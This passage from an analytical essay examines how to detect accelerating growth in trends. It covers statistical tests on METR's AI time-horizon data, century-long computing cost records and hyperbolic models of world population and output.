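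The thresholds of 2.9 and 3.6 standard errors assume that she already knows the size of the noise. If she has to estimate it from the same 14 points, they rise to about 3.0 and 4.1. The BIC also assumes that she had only a vague idea of $c$ beforehand. If she had correctly predicted the exact curvature, 2.4 standard errors would be enough for even odds. The amount of acceleration she can detect also depends on the noise. An $R^2$ of 0.98, the figure for METR's straight line, implies a scatter of about 0.4 doublings in a series like this one. With that much scatter, a fall in the doubling time from 12 months to 5 would bring her from 5% to even odds.

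Under the AI 2027 rule, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In such a record, with the same 7-month average, the doubling time would fall from 11.5 months to 3.9 over the six years. The curvature would typically be 2.1 standard errors, giving a Bayes factor of only about 2.3 and raising her probability of acceleration from 5% to 11%. (If she had specified the 10% rule beforehand, it would rise to about 31%.) One more year on the same path would raise the curvature to 3.9 standard errors and her probability to about 96%. So a sceptic can doubt a real, steep acceleration for years and then have to accept it within a year.

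### Errors that move together

All of this assumes that errors are independent. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in their series are highly correlated between models, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's score. They are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single point, since an error that raises all the points equally changes neither the slope nor the curvature. Errors shared only by neighbouring points are a bigger problem, because a run of high values at the end of a record looks like acceleration.

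If the correlation between neighbouring points is 0.5 and fades with distance, the true standard error in the example is about 30% larger than the formula gives. The Bayes factor then falls from 19 to about 3, which raises the 5% prior to 14% instead of 50%. Counting related models as separate points overstates the evidence by a similar amount. If the 14 models are really seven pairs of nearly identical models, the Bayes factor again drops from 19 to about 3. In their regressions on computing records, Nagy and colleagues allowed for correlation that decays exponentially with the time between two points.

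Permanent shocks make acceleration even harder to detect. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, a lucky year raises every later point, and extra measurements between the first and the last add almost no information. With a yearly shock of $K$ doublings, the standard error of $c$ is about $1.7K/T^{1.5}$. Their rule of thumb for the size of the shocks would put $K$ at 1.3 for a series that doubles every 7 months. The standard error of the change in growth rate over six years would then be 1.8 doublings a year, more than twice the figure above. METR's series has been smoother than that, so the standard error for time horizons is probably between the two figures.

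Oceanographers have the same difficulty with sea level, which rises unevenly because of slow natural swings. *Minimum record length for detecting a prospective uniform sea level acceleration* gives formulas for how long a tide-gauge record must be, which depends on the size of the acceleration, the noise and the autocorrelation. Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014), in *Timescales for Detecting a Significant Acceleration in Sea Level Rise*, artificially extended real records to 2100. They found that the most important step towards early detection is understanding and subtracting the slow swings. For a technology, this would mean estimating how much of a recent spurt came from a one-off cause, such as a new training method, and testing the rest for acceleration.

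### Record-setters and stretching scales

Many technology series include only data points that set a record. Nagy and colleagues kept only such points, which meant they didn't have to track every product. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR likewise adds models mainly when it expects them to advance the frontier.

A model that sets a record owes its score partly to ability and partly to luck, and the luck grows with the number of contenders. With noise of 0.7 doublings, the better-scoring of two equally good models scores 0.4 doublings too high on average, and the best of ten scores 1.1 too high. If the field becomes crowded late in the record, the trend seems to steepen even though the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress because recent months contribute more points. To guard against this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities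 Accelerated?* (2026) repeated its tests on a series interpolated day by day between records.

The points at the ends of a record matter most for detecting acceleration, but they are often the worst measured. In the 14-point example, the two oldest and two newest points supply about 60% of the information about curvature. In METR's long series, the estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 still come from an older set of tasks, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because the task suite has too few tasks of that length.

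METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that estimates for the most capable models can behave oddly. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Changing its few failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes lowered the estimate to 9 hours, because the fitted success curve became steeper. Errors in the task lengths also push the top estimates up. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. One correction for this lowered the Opus 4.6 figure by 36%, though the analysis could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. If the last two points of the worked example needed the same 36% reduction, the error would add 0.6 standard errors of curvature, enough to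 raise a Bayes factor from 4 to 19.

Time horizons may seem to accelerate because equal steps on their logarithmic scale are not equally difficult for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Steady improvement in AI ability would look like a jump in time horizon across the flat range, even if the horizons were measured accurately. The trend would falsely appear to accelerate if the data ended in that range, or to slow down if the data began there.

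METR's published points avoid most of this distortion, partly by luck. Its method assumes that the relation is straight, and Nguyen and Fithian found that its estimates track underlying ability almost exactly, more closely than their own corrected horizons do. But they see no reason to expect the relation to stay straight for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

Kwa and colleagues' own paper includes an example of a bad scale. Their method gave a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The SWE-bench time labels were probably part of the reason. METR's contractors took about 33 minutes on average to fix four bugs that were labelled as taking under 15 minutes and that the conversion counted as 3.9 minutes each. Labels that are too short only for easy tasks make older, weaker models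 look worse than they were, which steepens the trend.

Changing the definition of a time horizon can also change the shape of the trend. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AI systems with human success rates at each task length instead of a fixed 50% success rate. It argues that the fixed standard understates how fast AI is approaching human-level performance on long tasks, but concedes that the available human data are too weak for an accurate forecast.

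### Bends found by searching

An analyst who notices that a chart steepens in 2024 and then tests for a break in 2024 will overstate the evidence for a break, because she chose the date after seeing that the data looked unusual there. Nagy and colleagues repeat the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that one can tell almost any story by choosing the segments. They use the fitting procedure to find the breakpoint rather than choosing it by eye.

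That removes the human bias, but the procedure still picks the date that happens to fit best. A Bayesian analyst corrects for this by averaging over all the dates she thought possible. Suppose ten dates seemed equally likely beforehand, and one gives a Bayes factor of 20 while the other nine give 1 each. The average is 2.9, which barely counts as evidence. If she had a reason to name the date in advance, such as the release of a new kind of system, she can use the full 20.

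Searching through many series causes the same problem. Among 20 independent series that are all perfectly exponential, there is a 37% chance that at least one appears to bend upward by two standard errors or more. Several series that bend together are better evidence, provided their errors are independent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on AI indices, questions whether the errors are independent for the 2024 speed-up that appears in both METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's general capability index. Both measures depend on benchmarks that people write with current models in mind, so a shared measurement flaw could explain the agreement.

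### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

Kwa and colleagues chose not to fit a double exponential to their 12 frontier models. A plain exponential already fitted the data very well, and a double exponential would fit about as well or better because it includes the plain exponential as a limiting case.

Even a fair comparison of fit may not show whether growth is accelerating. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four paths for AI ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fit the data about equally well, but the straight line reached a 125-year time horizon in mid-2032 on average, and the quadratic in late 2029. The paper also tests a curve with a finite-time singularity. The estimated date of the singularity stayed where the prior had put it, so the data contained practically no information about that date.

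It is easy to compare curves unfairly by accident. One analyst reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's series much better than an exponential. *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential* traced this result to the analyst's code, which fitted the hyperbola to the raw values and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in raw values. This penalised the exponential for its misses on the newest and largest points. When both curves were fitted to the raw values, the exponential had about half the hyperbola's squared error, and its advantage was even larger on logarithms. The analyst accepted the correction.

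In an out-of-sample test, like the one in the 2013 study of technology costs, the analyst fits each curve to the earlier data and scores its forecasts of the later data. A flexible curve that has fitted the noise usually does badly in such a test, because the noise in the later data is different. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the first four or five points of each series and scored their predictions of all the later points. It then added one point at a time to the fitting data and repeated the test until the series ended. Before running the comparison, it chose errors within six months of the cutoff as its main score. It also dropped observations one at a time to see whether the ranking changed.

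To test how well a curve forecasts, the hidden data must come later than the data used to fit it. METR's analyst also tested success curves on hidden data, but hid families of tasks, which measures how well a curve predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks today, not next year. Out-of-sample tests are also limited because a short series allows only a few forecasts, and these overlap, so one surprising model can count against a curve many times. Hindsight can also influence which curves are tested. On three of Epoch AI's four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for the rest. But nobody would have proposed that split before reasoning models existed.

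### One kink or a continuing bend

Even if the 14 points show the full 2.9 standard errors of curvature, enough to prefer a smooth curve to a single straight line, they barely distinguish that curve from a piecewise exponential with one kink in the middle. It accounts for 94% of the curvature. In the example, its doubling time is 10.9 months for the first three years and 5.2 months for the next three. The data favour the smooth curve over the piecewise exponential by a factor of only about 1.3.

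The data would favour the smooth curve over the kink by 19 to 1 only if the curvature were about 9.7 standard errors above zero. Reaching that level would take nearly ten years of data instead of six, given the same curvature and the same frequency of new points.

Over the next three years, the kinked line predicts 125-fold growth and the smooth curve about 1,600-fold. But after six months, the earliest a forecaster could check, they predict 1.2 and 1.5 doublings, a difference well within the noise of a single measurement.

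Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in records of a century or more. Piecewise exponentials and hyperbolas both fit better than a plain exponential, but the data couldn't rule out either one. Nagy and colleagues still expected the piecewise curve to forecast poorly, since a trend that has broken once may break again. That is a fair objection to extending the latest exponential segment for decades, but it doesn't support the hyperbola, because the next break could speed growth up or slow it down.

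A sudden change of pace, by contrast, can be detected quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) simulates a sudden doubling in the rate at which AI models' underlying ability improves. With scores from many models on many benchmarks, and moderate noise, a fit with one breakpoint detected the change within two to three months. Detection was this fast because the fit pooled many scores and because it is easier to test whether the slope is steeper after a break than before it.

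## A century of computing, storage and bandwidth

Acceleration is much more likely to show up in records of a century or more than in six years of data. The 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues used such long records, which makes it the strongest statistical case against the exponential default. They tested six measures of information technology, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and rejected constant exponential growth in all six.

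The data came from a 2006 paper by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee. They measured the service a technology performs, whatever the device, so a punched card and an optical disk can appear on the same chart. For storage, data transmission and calculation, they tracked one measure of raw performance, such as the amount of data that fits into a given volume, and one of performance per dollar. The calculation series runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Koh and Magee fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale and judged all six trends to be roughly exponential.

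### Rejecting the straight line

When Nagy and colleagues examined what Koh and Magee's straight lines left over, they found that the trends curved and that the errors were not independent of one another. They replaced the line, using only the points that set a record, with

$$\log y(t) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\bigl(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\bigr) + \varepsilon(t)$$

The errors $\varepsilon(t)$ may be correlated between nearby years. The shape parameter $\lambda$ is $-B$, so a negative $\lambda$ means a hyperbola. The estimate of $\lambda$ was negative and statistically significant for every measure.

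In this model the doubling time shrinks by a constant $B \ln 2$, or about $0.69B$, years per year until it reaches zero at the singularity. With $B = 0.05$, the doubling time gets 13 days shorter each year, and a technology that now doubles every 18 months is 43 years from its singularity. With $B = 0.025$ it would be 87 years away, and with $B = 0.075$ it would be 29. A small error in $B$ therefore moves the date by decades, and Nagy and colleagues concluded that their estimates were much too uncertain to give meaningful dates.

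The six rejections are not independent, because the two measures in each pair follow the same succession of inventions. A sudden gain in calculating speed, for example, tends to change the growth rate of the cost series too. Still, the growth rate rose in all three fields of technology, which is good evidence against a single constant rate over a century.

### Three ways to bend

The straight line was rejected, but the differences between the curves that might replace it were too small to rank them. The piecewise exponential had a better BIC than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, all except raw bandwidth, although it has one more parameter. The double exponential had a worse BIC than the hyperbola on four. If two curves were equally good and the six measures independent, a given curve would still have the better BIC on at least five measures 11% of the time.

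The double exponential comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, who argued in 2001 that the growth rate of computing was itself growing exponentially. Some of his equations have solutions with a finite-time singularity, but he rejected those. Elsewhere he uses "exponential" more loosely. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, blames this loose usage for Kurzweil's dispute with the researcher Ilkka Tuomi. Tuomi criticised claims that computing trends were exponential in the strict sense, and Kurzweil answered as if Tuomi had denied that computers had improved much.

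Nagy and colleagues also offered a possible reason for the hyperbola. In their theory, an innovation has many requirements and arrives only when the last of them is met. If the requirements are sufficiently independent, the arrival dates follow one of three standard distributions for the largest of many random numbers. With a further assumption about how the costs of separate technologies add up, performance follows exactly the formula with $\lambda$. It grows hyperbolically if there is a latest possible date for the innovation, and exponentially or more slowly if there isn't. The theory explains the form of the curve but gives no reason to expect acceleration, because the sign of $\lambda$ still has to be estimated from the data.

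### The break of the 1940s

A separate, more detailed record for computing shows where the bend came from. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected speeds and costs for 253 devices, starting with clerks who worked by hand. The early machines could do little but add, so he measured how fast they added. For later machines he used broader benchmarks, and he linked the results into one index. To check the index, he had a recent personal computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person on this test and 410 billion times as fast in the index, so the acceleration is unlikely to come from linking different tests.

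Nordhaus then estimated a separate rate of decline for the cost of computing in each period. In ordinary percentages and halving times, his results are:

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
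| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

The best-fitting date for the first break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well. The break coincides with the change from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates for the early machines can differ by a factor of three. But an error of that size couldn't hide a break after which costs fell about 90-fold in ten years.

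After 1945, the halving time for the cost of computing lengthened for three decades, fell sharply around 1985 and then lengthened slightly again. A hyperbola or a double exponential would have made it shrink steadily. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. By his averages, the cost halved every 22 months from 1945 to 1980 and every 13 months after that, but almost all of this acceleration came from the jump around 1985.

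### Doubling times after 2006

Nagy and colleagues wrote that their curves might separate as more data arrived. The computing series now allow such a test, and doubling times have lengthened on every measure below.

| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest computer on the TOP500 list | 13 months (1993–2014) | 24 months (2014–2026) |
| All 500 computers combined | 14 months (1993–2013) | 24 months (2013–2018) |
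| Slowest computer on the list | 13 months (1994–2008) | 19 months (2009–2014) |
| CPU throughput per dollar | 14 months (2000–2005) | 33 months (2005–2015), then 71 months (2015–2022) |
| GPU performance per dollar | 25 months (2006–2015) | 44 months (2015–2022) |

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. In June 1993 the leader managed 59.7 billion operations a second. By June 2014 the leader reached 33.86 petaflops, or nearly 34 million billion operations a second (The Register, 2014). The top speed had therefore doubled about every 13 months. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) put LineShine, a new Chinese machine, first in June 2026 at 2,198 petaflops, and it still led with the same score in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). If the 13-month doubling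 had continued after 2014, the top speed in June 2026 would have been about 33 times LineShine's.

The figures for the whole list come from TOP500 (2018) and from eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer*, which also gives growth rates for the machine in last place. Combined performance used to grow faster than Moore's law because buyers put more chips into each system. The list's compilers noticed the slowdown early and reported that performance had grown more slowly than Moore's law since about 2013, even though processor cores per system were still increasing.

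These rankings also reflect budgets and owners' willingness to take part. The Next Platform (2025) pointed out that some large centres, including national laboratories in China, submit no results. Since 2008, machines have tended to stay on the list longer. The November 2026 edition had only 27 new systems, by far the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres absorbing the new hardware. The list therefore probably understates the growth of the largest machines.

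Cost per calculation is a better test of the technology than speed, because a buyer can always get a faster machine by spending more. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 with prices for CPUs and GPUs. CPUs are general-purpose processors, while GPUs, originally built for graphics, do many simple calculations in parallel and now run most AI. In the table, CPU throughput is the number of whole-number tasks a chip completes in a given time. The cost of CPU throughput fell from 2000 to 2005 at almost the same rate that Nordhaus found for 1995 to 2006, so the later slowdown is unlikely to come from the change of data.

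Throughput is a fairer measure of CPU progress than the average of Coyle and Hampton's four benchmarks, because modern chips gain most of their speed by running several cores at once. The average has a far longer halving time, 21 years after 2015, but it is misleading because it includes a benchmark on which the cost rose by about 15% a year. That benchmark measures how fast a chip finishes a single task in decimal arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar uses pushed up prices, and that pandemic shortages may have contributed. They date the overall slowdown to the mid-2010s, and the published version of their paper, *21st century progress in computing*, dates it to 2010, but CPU progress had already slowed after 2005.

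The change around 2005 had a physical cause. Until then, a chip's power use depended on its area, not its number of transistors, so engineers could add transistors without overheating the chip. When that stopped being true, clock speeds stalled. Transistor counts kept growing in line with Moore's law, but each doubling improved performance less.

Two other comparisons look more favourable. In 2014, Rieber and a co-author extended Koh and Magee's own series on calculations per dollar with newer processors and reported that the trend was still exponential, but not that it was steepening. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of the calculations needed to train a current AI model on the hardware of three different years. The estimates are $9 billion trillion for 1946, $12 billion for 2012 and $105 million for 2026, which means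 the cost halved every 20 months up to 2012 and every 25 months since. The 2026 estimate is for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses and the 2012 estimate is for full precision, so recent progress in like-for-like calculation was slower than this suggests.

### What each curve would have forecast

Nordhaus's figures allow a rough out-of-sample test. Suppose that in 2006 a forecaster had drawn a double exponential and a hyperbola through his two averages for the electronic era, placing each average at the middle of its period. Suppose she had also tried three constant rates. Her forecasts for how far the cost of computing would fall by 2022 would have been:

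| Rule | Forecast fall in cost, 2006–2022 |
|---|---|
| Average rate since 1850 | 21-fold |
| Average rate since 1945 | 1,300-fold |
| Average rate since 1980 | 28,000-fold |
| Double exponential | 3.2 million-fold |
| Hyperbola, with its singularity in about 2035 | 2.6 billion-fold |

On Coyle and Hampton's figures, the cost actually fell about 22-fold for CPU throughput and 71-fold for GPUs. The comparison isn't exact, because Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips. Buyers may also have made a one-off gain by switching from CPUs to GPUs, but even if that gain was a hundredfold, the total would be about 7,000-fold, and the hyperbola's forecast would still be more than 300,000 times too high.

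The average growth rate since 1850 came closest, but only by luck. It is low because it includes nearly a century of almost no progress, and it would have failed badly for most of the electronic era. The constant rate since 1980 was also far too fast. Nagy and colleagues had warned that the trend in computing might break again, and it did, this time by slowing. So the test is strong evidence against extrapolating the acceleration, but it doesn't show that forecasters can safely extend the latest constant rate for 16 years.

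Someone who believes in long-run acceleration can answer that progress also slowed in the decade after 1975, before costs began to halve every 11 months, and that new kinds of AI chip might bring a similar speed-up. That is possible, but a theory of acceleration that allows for slow spells of 15 years or more is little help in predicting the next three to five.

### One step or a law of acceleration

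Defenders of the exponential default can also reply that engineers replaced mechanical calculators with electronic computers only once, so the bend in the century-long records may show one large step and no general tendency to accelerate. Even then, a regression that allowed only smooth curves would give a negative $\lambda$. The success of the piecewise fits is consistent with this explanation.

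The later history of computing supports the reply. In Nordhaus's data, computing costs fell more slowly in the decade after transistors entered computers in the mid-1950s than in the decade before, and the same was true of the first microprocessor in 1971. If new technologies regularly raised the growth rate, costs should have fallen faster after each. The jump around 1985 came without a new basic technology. Nordhaus stresses that progress in the three decades before he wrote came from refining one design, the stored-program computer running on descendants of the first microprocessor.

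New technologies seem mainly to have kept growth going as old ones reached their limits. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) describes this pattern of successive S-curves for computation, storage and bandwidth. Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues likewise described half a century of performance gains as steady and continuous, despite sweeping changes in the machines, in *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing*.

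Even if the break of the 1940s was a single step, a forecaster who extended the old rate from 1945 would have been wrong by a factor of nearly 90 within ten years. The record gives good reason to expect occasional large changes in the growth rate, though little reason to expect the rate to keep rising. Nordhaus's data contain one clear upward break since 1945, in 1985. One break in about 75 years would mean a 6% or 7% chance in any five-year period, but a single event is a very weak basis for such an estimate.

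Switching to the faster rate of progress seen after 1985 would have improved forecasts. A forecaster in 1990 who extended that rate to 2005 would have overestimated progress by a factor of about four, while one who extended the 1975 to 1985 rate would have underestimated it by a factor of about 700. Expecting the halving time to keep shrinking, however, would have led to errors within a few years, because it rose from 11 months to 14 after 1995.

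## World population and output: hyperbolic growth that stopped

The case for extrapolating acceleration in computing rested mostly on curve fitting. World population is a better test of such extrapolation, because a hyperbola fitted nearly two thousand years of data and economists later found a convincing mechanism for it.

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

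$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. The curve is a hyperbola with $B \approx 1.01$ in the growth-rate family, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. At any date, the next doubling takes about half the time left until the singularity. That was 34 years in 1960 and would have been a little over five in 2016.

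The choice of day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the population mathematician Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the estimated date had an error of five and a half years either way. That margin was probably too narrow, since *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a singularity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to stop the growth before the population became infinite.

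Population growth really had accelerated. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted the same date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A forecaster in 1800 who instead assumed constant exponential growth at the average rate since 1650 would have predicted about 1.5 billion people in 1960, half the actual number.

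### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

The table compares the hyperbola with the actual population and with a forecast that extends the 1950s growth rate, 1.8% a year, from the actual population in 1960. All figures are in billions. The actual figures for 1970 to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Actual population | Hyperbola | Constant growth at the 1950s rate |
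|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 26.6 | 9.0 |

The hyperbola underestimated world population for thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the predicted level in 1994, halfway to the singularity. The curve was too high by 13% in 2000 and by a factor of 3.4 in 2020. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also dates the failure to the 1990s.

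Constant growth did better than the hyperbola at every date in the table. It started from the true 1960 figure, which helped, but a hyperbola moved up to start there too would have given 29 billion for 2020. The choice of period for measuring the growth rate mattered much less than the choice of curve. Under Hilton's rule, a sixty-year forecast would have been based on the growth rate since 1900, which gives 5.6 billion for 2020, 28% too low.

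The level of the population was also a poor guide to whether growth was still accelerating. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968. Population grew at 1.9% a year in the 1970s, the same rate as the hyperbola, but at 1.8% in the 1980s against the hyperbola's 2.4%, and at 1.4% in the 1990s against 3.2%. It stayed above the hyperbola until the mid-1990s only because it had pulled ahead earlier. Umpleby's article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* appeared in 1987, nearly two decades after the growth rate peaked. The growth rate is therefore a better guide to whether a trend is still accelerating, even though the level is easier to measure.

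### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave only a loose reason for their formula. Animals in a confined space compete for food, so crowding slows population growth. They argued that people can communicate and work together, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards. Kremer turned this idea into an economic model with three steps.

He began with output, which depends on technology $A$, population $p$ and a fixed amount of land:

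$$Y = A p^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is less than 1, so with more people on the same land, each produces less. The second step, from Thomas Malthus, is that when income per person is above subsistence, population grows until income falls back to that level. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people instead of making them richer. A 1% improvement in technology supports $1/(1-\alpha)$ per cent more people, or 3% more if land's share of output, $1-\alpha$, is a third.

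The third step concerns ideas. If one farmer uses a plough, another can't use it at the same time, but any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and all of them can use every one. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = g\,p$$

where $g$ measures how inventive each person is. Putting the steps together gives

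$$\frac{\dot p}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

This is the hyperbola with $B = 1$. If technology improves by 0.1% a year, population can grow by 0.3%. Once the population has doubled, there are twice as many inventors, so technology improves by 0.2% a year and population grows by 0.6%.

Kremer tested the equation on 37 periods from a million years ago to 1990. The growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. He argued that random errors in the old population figures should weaken this relationship, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast.

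He also compared regions that had been isolated from one another, which doesn't require fitting a curve through time. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, where people lacked even the boomerang. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking matches the order of the regions' land areas, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if size didn't matter. There are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and soil, but the result is hard to explain if population doesn't affect the rate of new ideas.

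### How rising incomes broke the loop

In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and higher output leads to more people. The last step depends on people having more surviving children as they get richer, which they did for most of history, when incomes were very low.

But population takes time to grow. As technology advanced faster, population could no longer keep up, and income per person rose above subsistence. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children as they grow richer, so higher output no longer led to faster population growth. With higher wages, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, and they spend more on educating each child. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Between the early 1950s and the late 2010s, the average number of births per woman worldwide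 fell from 5.0 to 2.5.

Growth doesn't have to stop when this link breaks, but it loses its reason to accelerate. Kremer discusses an equation from the economist Charles Jones that shows why:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{g\,p}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

If $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. If population grows at a constant rate $n$, technology eventually grows at the constant rate $n/(1-\phi)$. With $\phi = 0.5$ and population growth of 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If population stops growing, the growth rate of technology gradually falls towards zero. The same theory can therefore produce hyperbolic growth while rising output increases the population, and exponential growth once it no longer does.

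*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses this reasoning to explain both the acceleration of the past ten thousand years and the constant growth in income per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years. Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that someone who holds this theory has no reason to be surprised that growth hasn't sped up since 1880.

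Kremer wrote 25 years after the growth rate had peaked, so he was explaining the slowdown rather than forecasting it. Even then, he found little evidence of a break in 1970 when he used a standard test and allowed for the unequal lengths of the periods. He believed that this slowdown was different from earlier ones because of its cause, which was rising incomes rather than war, plague or tyranny.

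By 1960, birth rates in rich countries were already well below their early nineteenth-century levels, which was evidence that output might not go on producing more people. The series that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted did not include this evidence. They were reassured that their forecast reached only 4% beyond the period covered by their data. The extrapolation was short in years, but it assumed growth rates that no human population had ever sustained worldwide, and it covered the period in which billions of people would become rich enough to want smaller families. Forecasters could not have predicted that change from the model's good fit or its sound mechanism.

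### World output and the year 2047

Total output might have kept accelerating after population growth slowed, since people were becoming richer. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, had grown along a steeper hyperbola than population. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), output up to 1973 was roughly proportional to the square of population. If population rises in proportion to $1/(t^*-t)$, output rises in proportion to $1/(t^*-t)^2$, which corresponds to $B = 0.5$.

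Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated $B$ for output with a more careful statistical method. Leaving out technicalities, his growth equation is

$$\frac{\dot y}{y} = s\,y^{B} + \delta + \text{random shocks}$$

The term $\delta$ stands for steady losses, such as forgotten skills and knowledge. The shocks feed into later growth, so a plague that delays one invention also delays whatever would have followed from it. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated each departure from it as a separate error.

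Using figures from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output would then take about 32% less time than the one before, compared with 10% less under the AI 2027 rule. In simulations starting from 2019 output, half of the futures reached infinite output by 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The chance of never reaching it was about $10^{-69}$, assuming that the equation is correct and will remain so.

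To test the equation against history, Roodman fitted it to the data before each date and simulated output at that date. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were at low percentiles. Growth was faster than the model predicted through the industrial revolution and has been slower than predicted in recent decades. If the model were right, the high and low results would be scattered at random rather than grouped by period.

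The slow decades also made the forecast later. With data ending in 2000, Roodman's median date for the singularity was 2031. With data to 2019, it was 2047, so nineteen more years of data delayed the date by sixteen years. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* compares this to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away.

World output growth slowed from about 3.2% in 1980 to 2.7% in 2014, according to *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015). Output grew about 2.7-fold over those years, so hyperbolic growth with $B = 0.55$ would have raised its growth rate to about 5.5%.

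For population, the predicted date of the singularity has moved much further. The 1960 fit put it in 2026. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) put it in 2052, give or take ten years, and Roodman's model applied to population alone gives 2175. A trend that is approaching a singularity should give a steadier date as evidence accumulates, as von Foerster and his colleagues thought theirs had between the times of Charlemagne and Napoleon.

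### One hyperbola or a few growth regimes

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, questions whether economic growth was hyperbolic from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century, meaning that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy.

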